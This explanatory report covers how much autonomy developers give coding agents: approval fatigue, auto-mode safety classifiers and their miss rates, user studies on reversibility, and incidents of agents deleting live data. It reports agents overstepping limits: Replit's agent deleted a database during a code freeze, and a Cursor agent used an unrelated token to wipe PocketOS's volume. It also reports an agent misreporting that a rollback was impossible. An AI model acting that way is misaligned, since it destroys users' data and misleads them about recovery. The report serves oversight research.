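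For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered, 82% were more willing to grant a permission if the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. Sixty-nine percent were less likely to allow deletion than other actions, and 23% would never allow it. One interviewee relied on Git and backups to recover from mistakes but still preferred to delete files personally.

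In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and asked what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, and 19% mentioned some way of limiting or undoing the damage from mistakes, such as rollback. Some developers may not have asked for ways to undo mistakes because Git already provides much of that ability.

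Developers' reported behavior fits the theory less well. Wu and colleagues found that differences between activities, such as testing or planning, explained only 2% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 28%. If developers set autonomy according to how bad a mistake would be, it should depend heavily on the kind of work. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, developers of safety-critical systems were more likely than others to approve actions without close review.

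Developers who gave agents more autonomy also did not use more safeguards. This counts against a simple version of risk compensation, but the evidence is weak because the safeguards included approval rules and restricted access, which are meant to prevent damage. The result might be different in a survey that asked about backups and rollback, which are used to undo it.

### Approval fatigue

Another reason for developers to stop approving each action is that it is tiresome. As requests pile up, people pay less attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

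Most requests are for harmless commands that a careful reader would approve, so high approval rates do not prove that people have stopped reading. Comparing these requests with plans, which Claude Code can present before it starts work, is more informative. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. Plans come up less often, and a developer can more easily judge whether a plan is sensible than whether a long command is safe.

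Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop may be because people who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose and might have been more careful on a real project.

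Salerno and colleagues found a similar loss of attention in their survey, where 34% of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. Many developers seem to focus on checking the code, although a command can do damage that never appears in it.

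Some users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. We can't calculate a risk from that count without knowing how many people use automatic approval safely. According to the paper, users accept the danger because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

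Fatigue from approving each step makes it harder to tell whether developers give agents more autonomy because failures do little harm. A developer who turns off approvals may believe that mistakes are easy to undo, or may be tired of clicking. The two motives can also reinforce each other, since a tired developer would have more reason to put up with the prompts if a mistake could destroy a week's work.

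### Checking only what is hard to undo

Anthropic's response was auto mode, a setting that replaces most manual approvals with automatic decisions. In the original design, it sorts actions into three groups:

- Actions that only read or search run without a check, as do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the developer can review them through version control.
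- Everything else, including shell commands and changes to files outside the project, goes to a classifier, which is an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action.

The product's rules now take reversibility into account. Version control lets a developer see an edit and reverse it, if someone committed the earlier version. For actions that would cause irreversible loss, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, the classifier is instructed to block them unless the user has authorised them. This is close to the policy that the arithmetic of retries supports, since it reserves review for the few actions that could do lasting harm.

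In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that the company's employees were using. It also missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to be helpful had gone dangerously beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage checks every action that reaches the classifier. On its own, it missed only 6.6% of overeager actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage reconsiders the actions that the first stage flagged. Anthropic gave up some safety for convenience by adding this stage, which removes nearly all the wrong blocks but lets more dangerous actions through.

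Easy retries can support caution as well as risk-taking, because they make wrong blocks less disruptive. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A wrong block therefore usually means one retry, so a developer could use a stricter check than if every block stopped the work.

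Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how closely the user checked requests before using auto mode. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off every check, but arguably a step backwards for those who read each request. The experiment with paid testers suggests that the second group is small. Testers refused dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

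Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a comparable system, described by Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Many actions run without review because they are on an approved list or take place in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach. A classifier judges the others by what the user asked for and how serious a mistake would be. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption for the user. Before this system, some business customers had roughly 40% of actions blocked.

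Cursor's 4% includes dangerous actions that the classifier was right to block, whereas Anthropic's 0.4% includes only mistaken blocks, so the two figures are not comparable. Gomes and McPeak do not report how many dangerous actions the system misses, which makes its safety harder to judge than its convenience.

### When autonomy becomes the default

Cursor has since turned on Auto-review by default for new users. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

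Anthropic also supported the decision with data from real use, drawn from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions and are a poor guide to ordinary ones.

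In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still advises developers to personally review agent actions that involve high-stakes changes to live systems.

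Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argued in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's developers can choose its level of autonomy separately from its capability. Changing the default changes that level for many users at once, including those who would never have opened the settings. It also makes later usage data harder to interpret. Before August 2026, a Claude Code user who stopped approving each action had chosen to do so, but now the same behaviour may mean only that the user left the settings alone.

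## What people hand over when an action cannot be undone: a user experiment

Usage data from coding tools cannot separate the effect of an undo button from the effects of fatigue, growing trust or a default setting. An experiment can come closer because the researchers assign everyone the same tasks. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, ran one at Virginia Tech with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can search files, run commands and send messages. The participants were 20 computer science undergraduates who had all used ChatGPT but had never used OpenClaw or anything like it.

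### Five tasks and seven ratings

Each student used the agent for five everyday tasks, with made-up documents and a test email account. The researchers chose tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility, and labelled them as follows.

| Task | What the agent did | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search | Found a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents | Low | Low | Yes |
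| Email | Wrote to a professor to ask for clarification, and sent the message | Moderate | Moderate | No |
| Internship advice | Compared three offers and recommended one | Low | Moderate | Yes |
| Schedule | Planned two days around assignments, a work shift and an exam | Low | Low | Yes |
| Submission check | Picked out the final version of an assignment and looked for missing material | Moderate | High | No |

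After each task the students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages.

| Rating | File search | Email | Internship advice | Schedule | Submission check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4.80 | 3.70 | 4.70 | 4.30 | 4.80 |
| Trust | 3.90 | 3.10 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Supervision required | 2.05 | 2.60 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Usefulness | 4.30 | 3.45 | 4.35 | 4.05 | 4.25 |
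| Knowing beforehand what the agent would do | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| Wish to approve actions first | 2.85 | 4.65 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| Need to check the result | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.65 | 3.15 | 3.35 |

The email drew the lowest trust and by far the strongest wish to approve first. Pochampally and colleagues used a Friedman test, which ranks each student's ratings across the tasks, to check whether the ranks differed by more than chance would produce. The ranks did differ for trust (χ² = 16.08, p = 0.003) and more clearly for approval (χ² = 34.95, p < 0.001). The students also agreed more about approval. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.44 for approval and 0.20 for trust.

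Wilcoxon tests then compared the tasks in pairs, with a correction for multiple comparisons. The wish to approve was stronger for the email than for every other task (adjusted p below 0.003 for each comparison). Trust was significantly lower for the email than for every other task except the schedule. Ratings for supervision, knowing what the agent would do and checking the result did not differ significantly between tasks.

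Of the five tasks, the submission check had the highest stakes, since handing in the wrong file could lose a student marks, yet it was the one where students least wanted an approval step. The researchers had labelled it irreversible, like the email, but the irreversible step was the submission itself, and the agent only said which file to submit. Students could look at the file before submitting it. They seem to have judged what the agent itself was doing rather than the stakes of the task.

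An older survey, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), collected nearly 1,000 responses about 100 tasks, from cleaning a house to medical diagnosis. It also found no significant correlation between people's willingness to delegate a task and their ratings of its risk, including how much harm a failure would do. Trust in the AI correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate.

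### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues define delegation regret as dissatisfaction with an action the user would not have approved, even when the result was good. All 20 students objected in their written comments on the email task that the agent had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions".

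That comment is hard to reconcile with the researchers' account that the agent went beyond what the students had authorised. The task was to draft and send an email, so the agent arguably did as it was told. A better explanation may be that the students could not know whether they wanted to send the email until they had read it. A preview then has option value, as does the month's delay before deleting an old database.

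Some of the regret concerned an action that users could undo in seconds, but only if they knew about it. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder, and one complained that it had not mentioned the new file.

The claim that the students regretted good results is weaker for the email than for the schedule. The email's success rating of 3.70 was the lowest of the five, and a mediocre email is reason enough to trust the agent less and to want to see the next one before it is sent. The students also had to name the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, so all of them had to complain about something. All 20 picked the same thing, which is still striking but does not show how much it bothered them. None ruled out using the agent, and on average they agreed strongly that they would use it in future with the right safeguards (4.45 out of 5).

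### Was it the missing undo?

The email was irreversible, but it also went out in the student's name to a professor, who may well grade the student's work. The experiment cannot show which of these features mattered, because it included no email that a student could recall and no task that did permanent damage only on the student's computer. One of the paper's headings credits irreversibility, but in their discussion Pochampally and colleagues conclude only that high stakes are not enough to produce the reaction. They call for an experiment that varies reversibility and outside visibility separately.

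Another problem is that everyone did the tasks in the same order. The email came second, after a harmless file search, so it was probably the first time the students saw the agent do something with consequences. By the fifth task they knew that it acted without asking. The result also depends on the version of OpenClaw in the study, which sent emails without showing them to the students first. A version with a preview might have produced no drop in trust.

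With only 20 students, small differences would mean little, but the gap in the wish to approve was about two points on a five-point scale. A bigger concern than the sample size is that the students gave ratings rather than making choices. Saying that you want to approve an action takes almost no time in a questionnaire, but in daily use each approval request takes time, and programmers accept nearly all of them or switch them off. The students might tire of previews after a month of routine emails. But they also knew that this email was going to a test account, and they might be more cautious with a real professor.

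### The rules people set at work

People who use agents for real work often also want to approve actions that cannot be undone. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, a September 2026 study of OpenClaw users, describes one whose only rule for supervising an outbound campaign was "nothing sends without a human". Users didn't mind being asked for approval, except when the agent asked again about a step they had already approved or asked somewhere they could not answer.

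A manager at Whop, an online marketplace, described a fuller set of rules to Asplund in *Operations at Whop on using Claude to ship product & automate ops*. The manager runs customer support and the fraud and safety team, and uses Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Every morning, the agent updates a spreadsheet of partners' requests. The manager checked for a week that it missed nothing, and now lets it run unsupervised. It also sends summaries to colleagues automatically. The agent drafts replies to outside partners, but the manager reads and sends every one, mostly correcting the tone. A person handles anything that involves security, compliance or moving money.

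The manager said these limits were needed because the consequences are serious and because someone has to be accountable, since "you can't point a finger at an AI". The manager also wanted a person involved before any final step, but did not give reversibility as a reason, although that reason appears in the AI-written summary published with the interview. Reversibility would not explain the rules very well, since neither a wrong summary read by colleagues nor a wrong email read by a partner can be unread, though the mistake in front of colleagues is easier to put right.

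This is one manager at one company, but together with the students' ratings it suggests that many people judge an action by whether anyone outside will see the result. That test flags emails and payments but misses deletions, which can destroy years of records without anyone outside noticing. Programmers seem more alert to this risk, since most in Salerno and colleagues' survey were less willing to allow deletion than other actions.

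Enforcing a rule also takes more than the agent's good behaviour. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. "Nothing sends without a human" is reliable only if the software gives the agent no way to send.

### Experiments that vary control

Better causal evidence comes from outside the study of agents, in experiments that randomly gave people different amounts of control and paid them by results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how high-school students had ranked in a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew to be off by 17.5 points on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

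In the first study, 32% of people chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. The second study varied the maximum adjustment. When no adjustment was allowed, 47% of people chose the model, compared with 71% when they could adjust by up to 10 points, 71% by up to five and 68% by up to two.

An adjustment of two points can barely reduce errors that average 17.5. Participants wanted some control but hardly cared how much. If people feel the same way about undo, a backup that covers little of the possible damage could lead them to delegate almost as much as one that covers all of it. They would carry far more risk than they realised. This is an extrapolation, because participants made their adjustments before the forecasts counted, which is closer to editing a draft than to undoing an action.

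People who had control at first were also more willing to give it up later. In a third study, 30% of those who could adjust the model in the first round chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had to use its forecasts as they were. This could help explain why experienced users of coding agents approve fewer actions. But the gap may also have arisen because the people who could not adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how inaccurate their own forecasting was.

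Control matters much less in some settings. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) had people choose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each adviser either left the final decision to the participant or made it alone, and offered either a good or a poor expected result. The table shows how much of the variation in preferences each feature explained in three experiments with about 210 participants each.

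| Experiment | Having the final say | Better expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary investment, 3% or 21% return | 1–2% | 20–26% |
| Investment of £1 in real money, same returns | Under 1% (not significant) | 21–25% |
| Imaginary dating service, 75% or 95% accuracy | 13–15% | 8–10% |

Investors cared little about the final say, probably because returns differed sevenfold and only £1 was at stake. But irreversibility does not explain why control mattered so much more in dating, since a lost pound is no easier to recover than a wasted evening. Dating and writing to a professor are both personal and involve another person, so Schaap and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that the students were reacting to the social side of the email.

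### Experiments that come closer to undo

In both sets of experiments, people exercised control before anything happened. Research on shops' return policies provides evidence about undoing an action afterwards, since a refund makes a purchase compensable. Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling (2016), in *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions*, combined the results of 21 papers and found that lenient policies increase purchases more than they increase returns. The policies that raised purchases were those that refunded more of the price or made returns easier. Steimer (2017), in *Sales Boost Strategies*, reports Janakiraman's explanation that shoppers find it easier to buy when they expect to get all their money back.

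This is the most direct support for the idea that people do more of something when reversing it takes little money or effort. It provides little evidence about rare disasters, though. A shopper who can get a full refund risks only some time and postage, while the shop bears the cost of the return, so part of the effect may be moral hazard.

Janakiraman and colleagues also found that people return fewer things when they have longer to return them. Perhaps they put it off, or get used to what they bought. If users also put off checking an agent's work because they can restore the old files at any time, a long undo period could leave more mistakes in place, though nobody appears to have tested this.

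*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment with agents. Its 37 participants supervised an agent working across several office and messaging applications, once through an ordinary chat window and once through an interface called TaskVM. TaskVM offered checkpoints and rollback, and marked each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Both conditions replayed the same recorded agent steps, so a better agent cannot explain any difference in the results.

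Participants trusted the agent more with TaskVM than in the chat window (5.54 versus 4.36 out of 7, p = 0.003) and felt more able to correct it. Eleven participants rolled back the agent's work a total of 17 times with TaskVM, while two did so a total of four times in the chat window. Most of the 17 rollbacks came in tasks where participants had not been asked to roll anything back, so people will use an undo function when they have it.

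However, TaskVM also showed users what the agent was supposed to change and what it had to leave alone, and an independent check confirmed the results. Any of these features could have raised trust. The participants never decided how much to delegate, so the study can't show whether they would have given the agent more freedom. Some of the extra trust may have been misplaced. In separate automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in only four of the six trials that required it.

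### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive test would give everyone the same agent and the same jobs, and randomly assign who can undo the agent's mistakes. Suppose participants supervise an agent that files documents, and they know it gets one job in ten wrong. Reviewing a job before it runs takes 5 cents' worth of their time and catches every mistake. A mistake reduces their bonus by $1, or by 10 cents if they have an undo button.

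The button cuts the average loss on an unreviewed job from 10 cents to one cent, so reviewing is worth the effort only without it. If people with the button reviewed fewer jobs, the experiment would show that people give agents more autonomy when failures cost less. It would also show whether they cut back on reviewing as much as the difference in losses justifies.

One job in 20 should include a clearly marked action that the button cannot reverse, to test whether undo makes people careless about things it does not cover. A mistake there costs participants $1 whether or not they have the button, so they should all keep reviewing those jobs. If people with the button reviewed them less often than people without it, they would be taking a risk that the button does not justify. Some of these actions should be messages to clients, and others should be permanent deletions that no outsider would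 see. A further set of messages should wait in an outbox, where the button can still stop them, so that the researchers can separate the effect of irreversibility from that of outside visibility.

A third group could have an undo button that reverses only one mistake in five. Their average loss on an unreviewed job would be 8.2 cents, so they should still review everything. If they skipped as many reviews as the people with a full undo, they would resemble the forecasters who settled for a two-point adjustment.

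Such an experiment would need many more people than studies of agents have used so far. If each person made a single choice, it would take about 390 people per group to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who skip the review. Having each person make several choices would reduce that number.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) argues that an undo command alone is not enough to justify giving an agent autonomy. Somebody must have saved the earlier state, have permission to restore it and have tested the recovery, and restoring it must not erase later work. Researchers can arrange all of this in a laboratory, but people at work may not discover that one of these conditions is missing until they need to recover something.

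## Deleted databases and files: when the undo was missing

Several people found out whether they could undo an agent's mistake only after the agent had deleted their data. Most of them got the data back, but they had to work without it in the meantime, and sometimes neither the agent nor the hosting company could tell them whether a copy still existed.

### Replit: a rollback that worked after all

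Replit is an online service where people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the investor Jason Lemkin had been using it for nine days to build a web app with a database of executives' contact details. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything, but the agent deleted the live database anyway.

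The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin wrote in a correction, which LatestLY reproduces, that "the rollback did work". Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses, according to a passage that The Stack quotes.

Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, an agent's claim about whether its own action is reversible is unreliable. A user who believed this one might have started re-entering the records, and a later rollback could then have erased the new work.

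The agent could do the damage because Replit did not automatically separate practice databases from live ones. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and within days Replit began separating the two. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. According to NDTV's *AI Tool Deletes Startup's Code, Then Covers It Up. CEO Issues Apology*, Masad also pointed out that users could already restore a project from backups with one click. This was little help to the user in this case, because the agent had just told him that restoring was impossible.

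### PocketOS: backups in the same place as the data

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its live database. The founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written while the data was still missing.

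The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single request that deleted the volume holding the live database in nine seconds.

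Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The two companies disagree about whose fault that was. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, but customers could limit one to a single project or environment. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and led users towards more access than they needed. Abdelwahab mentions no way to limit an ordinary token to one kind of action, such as managing domains.

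Two safeguards that PocketOS might have relied on did not work:

- **The delay.** Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent used the API, where deletion was immediate.
- **The backups.** Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared along with the data. The newest backup that Crane could find elsewhere was three months old.

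On Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

Railway keeps offsite backups for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, even for customers who haven't set up their own. By 27 April it had restored the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). PocketOS and its customers therefore lost a weekend but not the data. The weekend might have gone better if they had known that a copy existed.

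On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API would take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions through the dashboard already did. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's scope clearer. Railway closed the gap between the API and the dashboard only after the PocketOS deletion drew wide attention, although the gap was already known. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume that had disappeared on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

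### A live database taken for a spare one

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website. The details come only from the developer's account on Reddit, which Antipov (2026) retold in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

The agent's task was to rework some pages that compared software tools. The developer had connected it directly to the live database and allowed it to explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure. The agent ran a command in a tool called Prisma that compares two versions of that structure. Prisma needs a spare database that it can empty and rebuild to make the comparison, but the agent gave it the address of the live one.

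Prisma reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from outdated instructions, which left out two of the tables. Users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared. Backups and other copies brought back most of the content, but the developer had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

A person reviewing the agent's commands could easily have approved this one, because it contained no word such as "delete" and would have been harmless with the address of a real spare database. Antipov recommends asking for confirmation before any Prisma migration command, including this one. That would have interrupted the agent, but the reviewer would still have had to spot the wrong address. Antipov also suggests giving agents read-only access to live data by default, which would have prevented the loss even if nobody understood the command.

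The agent did one thing better than Replit's. It stopped, checked for damage and immediately told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

### The television season that an agent probably did not delete

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about five weeks before its premiere. According to Örn's (2026) summary of the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, anonymous sources said that the production company had given an agent access to the server and that hundreds of days of work were gone. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

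TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that AI was responsible. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027. The loss is therefore compensable, but only with more editing work and a long delay.

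The case should not count as damage by an agent, because a named executive's account of an investigation is better evidence than a claim from anonymous sources. But Tom's Hardware blamed an agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, and reported TV4's denial further down. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, mentioned human error under the headline and then described the agent's deletion as fact.

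If TV4 is right, the case is also a useful comparison for deletions by agents. People were deleting important files by mistake long before anyone used agents, and when the backup fails, a person's mistake is just as damaging as an agent's.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system at Amazon Web Services, its cloud division, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours.

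Amazon publicly rejected this account. It blamed a misconfigured role, which gave the engineer broader permissions than intended, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it.

The two accounts disagree about whether to blame the agent or the permissions. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not dispute the 13 hours or Kiro's decision to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but that doesn't mean a person would do so as often. On that question, Amazon said only that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

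The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it had affected Amazon Web Services "entirely false", and later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

### Why the mistakes were hard to undo

Deleting and rebuilding is often the best way to fix a test system. Engineers set up test environments to be disposable, and an agent that rebuilds one saves time. PocketOS's agent and Kiro both used this method on something that customers were using, and the July agent treated a live database as if it were disposable. The method is sound where mistakes are reversible, but an agent can also use it where they are not.

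It is harder to know why an agent failed to notice the difference. When asked, the PocketOS agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane called this a confession, but a language model can give a plausible explanation without reliable access to what caused its behaviour, and Replit's agent had been wrong about a much simpler matter. The records of what the agents did are better evidence than their explanations.

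People can also carry habits from one interface to another. Anyone who had restored a volume in Railway's dashboard had good reason to think deletions at Railway were reversible. They would have had to read the documentation to learn that an agent using the API had no such protection.

These cases suggest that people misjudge which actions are reversible, but they do not show that people gave agents more autonomy because they expected to be able to undo mistakes. Crane never decided to let the agent delete anything. The agent gained that ability from a token whose permissions nobody at PocketOS had understood. The developer in July did choose to give the agent wide access to live data, but Antipov does not say whether the backups influenced that choice.

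The PocketOS backups also show how important it is to keep the undo out of the agent's reach. Suppose each attempt by an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting data worth $100,000. As in the opening example, an attempt costs $1 and a person would do the task for $100.

| Backup | Chance of permanent loss per attempt | Expected loss per attempt | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same command deletes it | 1 in 10,000 | $10 | 11% |
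| Separate, and fails 1 time in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | $1 | 2% |
| Separate, and fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.10 | 1.1% |

A separate backup that works nine times out of ten cuts the expected loss by 90%, but a backup inside the deleted volume doesn't reduce it, however reliable the storage is. An owner who mistakes the first kind of backup in the table for the last would underestimate the expected loss a hundredfold, and would delegate tasks that the agent fails far too often to justify the risk.

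### Adding an undo or adding a reviewer

Replit and Railway responded mainly by making mistakes easier to contain or reverse, while Amazon added more checks and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that none of the failures involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

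The internal documents are harder to reconcile with the denial. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an early version of a meeting document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Somebody removed the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. In another passage, which CNBC reported, Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Whether or not Amazon adopted a formal rule about AI, extra checks for the most critical systems are a sensible use of reviewers' time.

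An undo window takes much less work than peer review. Railway's delay requires nothing from customers unless they want a volume back, whereas a reviewer has to spend time on every change. But the delay protects only data. If an agent deletes a system that customers are using, they lose access at once, and the owner still has to notice the problem and restore the system. This happened in Kiro's 13-hour outage and PocketOS's weekend disruption. To prevent such losses, someone or something has to stop the action before it happens.

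### Instructions and tests

Written rules did not prevent the deletion. Cursor's standing instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them, and PocketOS had added its own project rules. After the deletion, the agent quoted the Git instruction and acknowledged that deleting a volume was worse than anything the instruction mentioned. Crane concluded that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

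Crane wanted hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as a text message to the owner. That would have stopped the deletion in April if the owner had read the message carefully. Approval fatigue is less of a problem here than with ordinary commands, because few people delete a live database often enough to get used to being asked.

Developers also test how agents behave. When Crane complained in public, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that the deletion should have been impossible and added, "We have evals for this." Evals are automated tests of an AI system's behaviour. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, which must also show users every destructive operation for review. But PocketOS was using Cursor's agent, which called the API directly, and tests of one agent give no assurance about another that holds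 the same token.

Even a very good score on such a test would leave a considerable risk. A model that avoids the destructive option in 99% of the situations where it is tempting would still choose it about ten times in 1,000 such situations. The number of those choices that did lasting harm would depend on the model's permissions and the backups, which the test does not measure. The test also cannot show how often such situations arise in real work. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of a small set of overeager actions, and that figure does not show how often such actions occur either.

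### How often does this happen?

The largest count comes from Cyera, which sells tools for securing data and AI systems. Its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which AI systems harmed an organisation without any outside attacker, or between five and six a month on average.

Cyera's researchers started with 7,246 public records from GitHub issues, incident databases, research papers, news reports and developers' discussions. They verified 344 of them, or fewer than 5%, as cases of real harm to organisations. The 188 are a subset of those cases. Cyera defines them in its report as the cases without an attacker, but describes them in a post on a developers' website as the cases that "hit production", meaning live systems. The 188 are not all deletions, as Cyera's categories also include exposed data, financial loss, unauthorised actions and records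 that an agent silently corrupted.

The count shows that such accidents happen in many organisations, but we can't work out how likely they are without also knowing how many tasks agents carried out. If agents caused 10 reported accidents in a million tasks one year and 40 in 10 million the next, the number of reported accidents would quadruple, but the rate per task would fall by 60%. Use of agents has grown so fast that we should expect the count to rise even if agents are becoming safer.

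The share of accidents that become public can also rise or fall. Many companies have no reason to announce that they lost data and recovered it. The Kiro outage became public only because employees talked to a newspaper. But a dramatic story about an agent now attracts coverage that an ordinary backup failure would not, as TV4 discovered.

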